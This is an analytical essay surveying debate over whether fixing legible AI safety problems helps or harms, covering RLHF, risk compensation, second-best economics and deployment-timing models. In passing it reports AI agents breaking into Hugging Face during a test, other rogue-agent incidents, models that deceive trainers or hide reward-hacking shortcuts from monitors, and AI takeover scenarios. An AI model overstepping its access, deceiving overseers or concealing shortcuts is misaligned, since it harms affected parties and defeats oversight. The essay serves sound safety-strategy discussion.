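Suppose that in any year when the hidden problems remain unsolved, researchers have about a 5% chance of solving them. Write $v$ for the chance that the visible problem causes no disaster, and $t$ for the year of deployment. Then

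$$P(\text{safe}) = v\,(1-e^{-0.05t})$$

The second factor is the chance that researchers have solved the hidden problems before deployment. It is 39% for deployment in year 10 and 33% for year 8.

Suppose a team fixes the visible problem, so $v$ becomes 0.98, and leaders deploy in year 8. Whether the fix helped depends on what the leaders would have done without it.

| What leaders would have done without the team's fix | Chance of safety without it | Chance of safety with it |
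|---|---|---|
| Waited until year 10, when somebody else had an equally good fix | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Deployed in year 10 with a 20% chance of visible failure | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Deployed in year 8 with a 20% chance of visible failure | 0.26 | 0.32 |

If the leaders would otherwise have waited, the team's successful fix reduces safety by about six percentage points. If they would have gone ahead in year 10 regardless, the fix's benefit roughly offsets the loss of two years. The benefit equals the loss when the chance of visible failure would have been about 18%. If they would have deployed in year 8 anyway, the fix improves safety with no offsetting loss.

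The argument that solving one problem can make things worse is strongest when leaders are careful about what they deploy. The more willing they are to deploy a system with obvious faults, the more reason there is to fix those faults.

### Whether anyone waits

Several people who commented on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders delay deployment when they know about a safety problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to lead companies to deploy even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third commenter thought today's releases were a poor test of this because they aren't very dangerous yet.

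Wei Dai replied that even if leaders ignore some legible problems, the argument still holds for problems that are likely to delay deployment. This is right, but there may not be many such problems. News that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic had prompted Dai's essay. One commenter assumed Carlsmith would work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and thought it extremely unlikely that the company would slow down because the document was poor. If the commenter is right, work on the document would improve the models without speeding up their release, as in the last row of the table.

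Two episodes from 2026 give some evidence on each side. In April, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. They were to use it to secure their software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the public version had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

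That looks a lot like Wei Dai's first three premises. A company saw a problem, held back, found a partial fix and went ahead, and the fix would not help with AI systems that are bad at philosophy. But the wait for a general release lasted only about two months, which corresponds to about half a percentage point of safety in the example above. Nobody outside the company knows how long it would have waited without the safeguards. The delay also gave other organisations time to repair their software.

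OpenAI's problems were at least as visible. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI still kept deploying new models, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest available to the public.

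OpenAI did respond to the break-in. It extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Forum user Noosphere89 wrote in *Noosphere89's Shortform* that the company was indicating it would delay Astra, though this is unconfirmed. Still, a break-in by hundreds of agents is about as legible as a safety problem gets, and it didn't stop deployment for long. Leaders seem to delay deployment a little for some problems, so the first row of the table understates the value of most fixes.

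### Problems that come into view slowly

Wei Dai says he treats legibility as all or nothing to keep the argument simple. A commenter objected that if people come to see a problem gradually, trying to solve it may be a good way to help them see it. For instance, researchers who build a small model that deceives its trainers are working on a solution and also showing sceptics what deception looks like. Another commenter thought the best time to work on a dangerous problem is probably just after it becomes legible, because researchers can then test their ideas.

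It also matters who can see a problem, since it may be obvious to alignment researchers but not to politicians, or to one company but not another. One commenter suspected that many people doing hands-on safety research already accept Wei Dai's logic and think they are following it. In the commenter's view, these researchers believe that company leaders can't yet see the problems they work on but will as AI improves, and they want a solution ready by then. On this account, they and Wei Dai disagree about which problems leaders will notice without help, and Wei Dai is much more pessimistic about the philosophical ones.

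Someone else suggested that most of those philosophical problems could wait until after deployment, provided the AI lets people correct it. In the example, the time available to solve them would then extend past year 8. But the same person noticed that the public could also use this power to change right answers into wrong ones.

The objection Wei Dai takes most seriously, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, is that solving visible problems may be a step towards solving hidden ones. In the example, work on the visible problem would help enough if it raised the yearly rate of progress on the hidden ones from 5% to 6.25%. Eight years would then achieve as much as ten did before, and even careful leaders would do no harm by deploying early. Wei Dai responds by asking whether the visible problem really is a prerequisite, and whether there are problems even less legible than the ones Christiano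 has in mind.

### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

This argument had already come up over RLHF. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He says that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, for mundane reasons such as the number of judgements required. So they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties, such as raters being unable to tell whether an action will have bad consequences. He argues that somebody had to show that the simple version worked before many people would care about how it fails.

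Christiano thinks "solve real problems one at a time" is how most fields make progress. He adds that more ambitious methods, including AI debate, need the same ingredients as RLHF, above all a reward learned from an expensive overseer. Building RLHF also taught people how to turn an alignment idea into a working system. He thinks Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work without having experience making such things work. He says each project should address a real failure, and he doesn't claim that all RLHF research is good.

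One charge against Paul Christiano is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF wasn't that important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it mattered. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that most of the benefit of slowing progress this way would be lost later, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less now and then catch up in a rush, leaving less time to study systems that are close to being dangerous.

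Critics also charge that RLHF hides problems and gives people a false sense of security. Christiano agreed that it can produce models whose outputs only look fine, but pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with deliberately weak overseers to study the result. He thought it was far too optimistic to expect companies faced with a superficial fault to look for a deep solution. He expected them to use RLHF later, or some cruder trick.

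He conceded that if no method based on human evaluation can ever align a dangerous AI, then RLHF was not a first step towards a solution and most of its benefits aren't real. But he didn't think anyone had shown this. He thought the existing arguments make it plausible that deceptive alignment will appear despite simple countermeasures, but "can't get you to 90% rather than 50%".

### Weeks lost to ChatGPT

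Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled by Christiano's claim that RLHF had little commercial importance. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was almost all that distinguished it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. He added that no other company focused on AI abilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

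Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chatbot and the public hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also complained that if everyone assigned credit this way, the effects attributed to ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else would add up to far more than all the investment in AI.

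Part of this was a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting total AI investment broadly, at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the $10 billion went more directly into building general AI than most investment did, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

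Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it. They still allow a rough check on how much harm is at stake. In the timing example, losing one to four weeks before year 10 costs between 0.06 and 0.2 percentage points of safety, and losing 8 to 16 weeks costs between 0.5 and 0.9. Even on Habryka's figures, then, RLHF would have been worth it if it improved the chance of safety by one point. (Habryka was also worried about large, careless companies joining the race, which this calculation leaves out.)

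It's much harder to say whether RLHF did lead to that point. Christiano admitted that he had expected the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong about the size by a factor of around a hundred. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while other people developed RLHF, which he considered the best argument that his work had little impact. Leike reported little progress in 2025 on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", which suggests that the later steps are still slow.

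A few weeks after the exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was insulting its users. It seemed to have had no RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that RLHF had made the difference between a product that could be sold and one that couldn't. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, and that training it to imitate highly rated answers could have worked much better.

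### When the fix feeds the hidden problem

John Wentworth agreed with much of Wei Dai's conclusion, but for a different reason. He complained that the ways people make progress on visible problems "often make the illegible problems actively worse", and RLHF was his main example. He wasn't very worried about Dai's concern that such progress would make leaders overconfident.

This charge doesn't depend on what leaders do. If a fix lowered the yearly rate of progress on hidden problems from 5% to 4%, and deployment stayed in year 10, the chance of safety would fall to 0.32, the same as when careful leaders deploy two years early. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which made the model's shortcuts harder to spot without stopping them. This is good evidence that a fix can slow progress on hidden problems, at least on a small scale. But that mistake was avoidable, so Wentworth's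 charge doesn't apply to every fix, though it is a reason to choose fixes carefully.

Wentworth was suspicious of Wei Dai's version because it amounts to opposing good changes on the grounds that other people might respond badly to them. He said the standard reply to such arguments is "good things are good", though he didn't fully endorse that reply. Wei Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could say the same, since everyone wants AI to be capable eventually and greater capability does harm only if someone deploys it before it is safe.

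Economists have a well-known reason to distrust the reply. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if something prevents an economy from meeting one condition for the best outcome, meeting the other conditions may no longer be desirable. Suppose each tin of paint costs a factory £20 to make and does £30 of damage to a river. The first tin is worth £100 to its buyer, and each further tin is worth £1 less. The factory has no competitors, so it makes only 40 tins to keep the price high. A government could fix the monopoly by allowing competition, or the pollution by charging the factory £30 a tin.

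| What the government fixes | Tins made | Value to everyone, after costs and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | £1,200 |
| Only the monopoly | 80 | £800 |
| Only the pollution | 25 | £938 |
| Both | 50 | £1,250 |

Fixing both the monopoly and the pollution is best, but fixing either one alone makes things worse, because the monopoly was keeping the pollution down. In Wei Dai's argument, the visible problem is like the monopoly, in that it is bad in itself but limits another problem.

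Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem means that we can't assume a partial fix will help, but it doesn't imply that partial fixes usually do harm. If the river damage were only £5 a tin, ending the monopoly would be an improvement even without a pollution charge. Anyone who claims that a particular fix does harm still has to work through that case.

### Drivers, pilots and AI companies

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to better safety by taking more risks. Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this effect after studying the seat belts and other equipment that American law began to require in cars in the 1960s. Engineers' estimates implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman (1975) concluded that drivers had cancelled out virtually all of the benefit, and some of his data suggested that the equipment had saved drivers' lives but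 led to more pedestrian deaths.

Later studies mostly contradict this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws, and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), reports that many other studies have found little or no compensation, although there is strong evidence for it in NASCAR stock-car racing. Compensation may also be slow, since drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer.

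Trammell's model shows how a perfectly rational company could end up with more accidents after its technology becomes safer. Let $S$ be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done, and let $C$ be how capable an AI the company deploys. The AI causes no catastrophe with probability $e^{-C/S}$. Survival is worth $C+k$ to the company, where $k$ is the value of life without the AI, and a catastrophe is worth zero. The company chooses $C$ to maximise

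$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $C = S-k$ if $S$ is greater than $k$. Otherwise the company deploys nothing. The chance of survival is then $e^{-(1-k/S)}$, which falls as $S$ rises. With $k=1$, the results are as follows, first with no limit on $C$ and then with a limit of 3:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
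|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When there is very little safety work, the company doesn't deploy because the risk is too high. As safety improves, deployment becomes worth the risk, and the chance of a catastrophe goes up. Once the company is doing everything it wants to do, it no longer offsets further safety work by taking more risk, so people are safer. Trammell gives the example of flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' early machines, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Since then, further safety work has made each flight much safer, because pilots gain very little from flying recklessly.

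This may explain why racing drivers compensate and ordinary drivers mostly don't. A racing driver can always benefit from a bit more speed. Trammell doesn't claim to know which kind of driver AI companies resemble. One reader replied that companies would compensate only if safety concerns were holding them back a lot, and that they weren't. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more dangerous. Competition could make compensation worse. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of rival developers, gives risk compensation as one reason safety breakthroughs might not make AI safer.

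Trammell suggests choosing safety work that companies can't easily offset. Other things being equal, improving the safety of a system they would release anyway is better than making it possible to release one they would have held back. Limits on capability would also help, as the last column of the table shows.

### Removing the warning signs

Governments and the public respond to safety work too. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, compares safety effort to a thermostat. Alarming incidents make people put more effort into safety, which reduces incidents, and people then relax. A charity that pays for research to prevent incidents may therefore achieve very little, because the incidents would have led companies or governments to do the same work. The essay adds that companies already have commercial reasons to do some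 safety work, so outsiders who do it for them are mostly saving them money.

It might even do slight harm. If only a serious but survivable incident would persuade governments to sign a treaty, then research that prevents the incident could prevent the treaty. The essay suggests that companies should ideally hold back some methods of restraining AI systems until those systems could take over the world without them, and then use them fully. Before that point, the methods mainly hide the danger. After it, they may be all that prevents a catastrophe. (The essay is more positive about ambitious alignment research and work on verifying treaties, neither of which makes warning signs less likely.)

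This is a dangerous plan to rely on. A real incident hurts people, and governments may respond badly or not at all. As the author concedes, small warnings might also prompt the work that prevents large ones. Worst of all, companies would have to know when their systems were about to become capable of taking over. The author doesn't know when that will be, but says it "could be soon."
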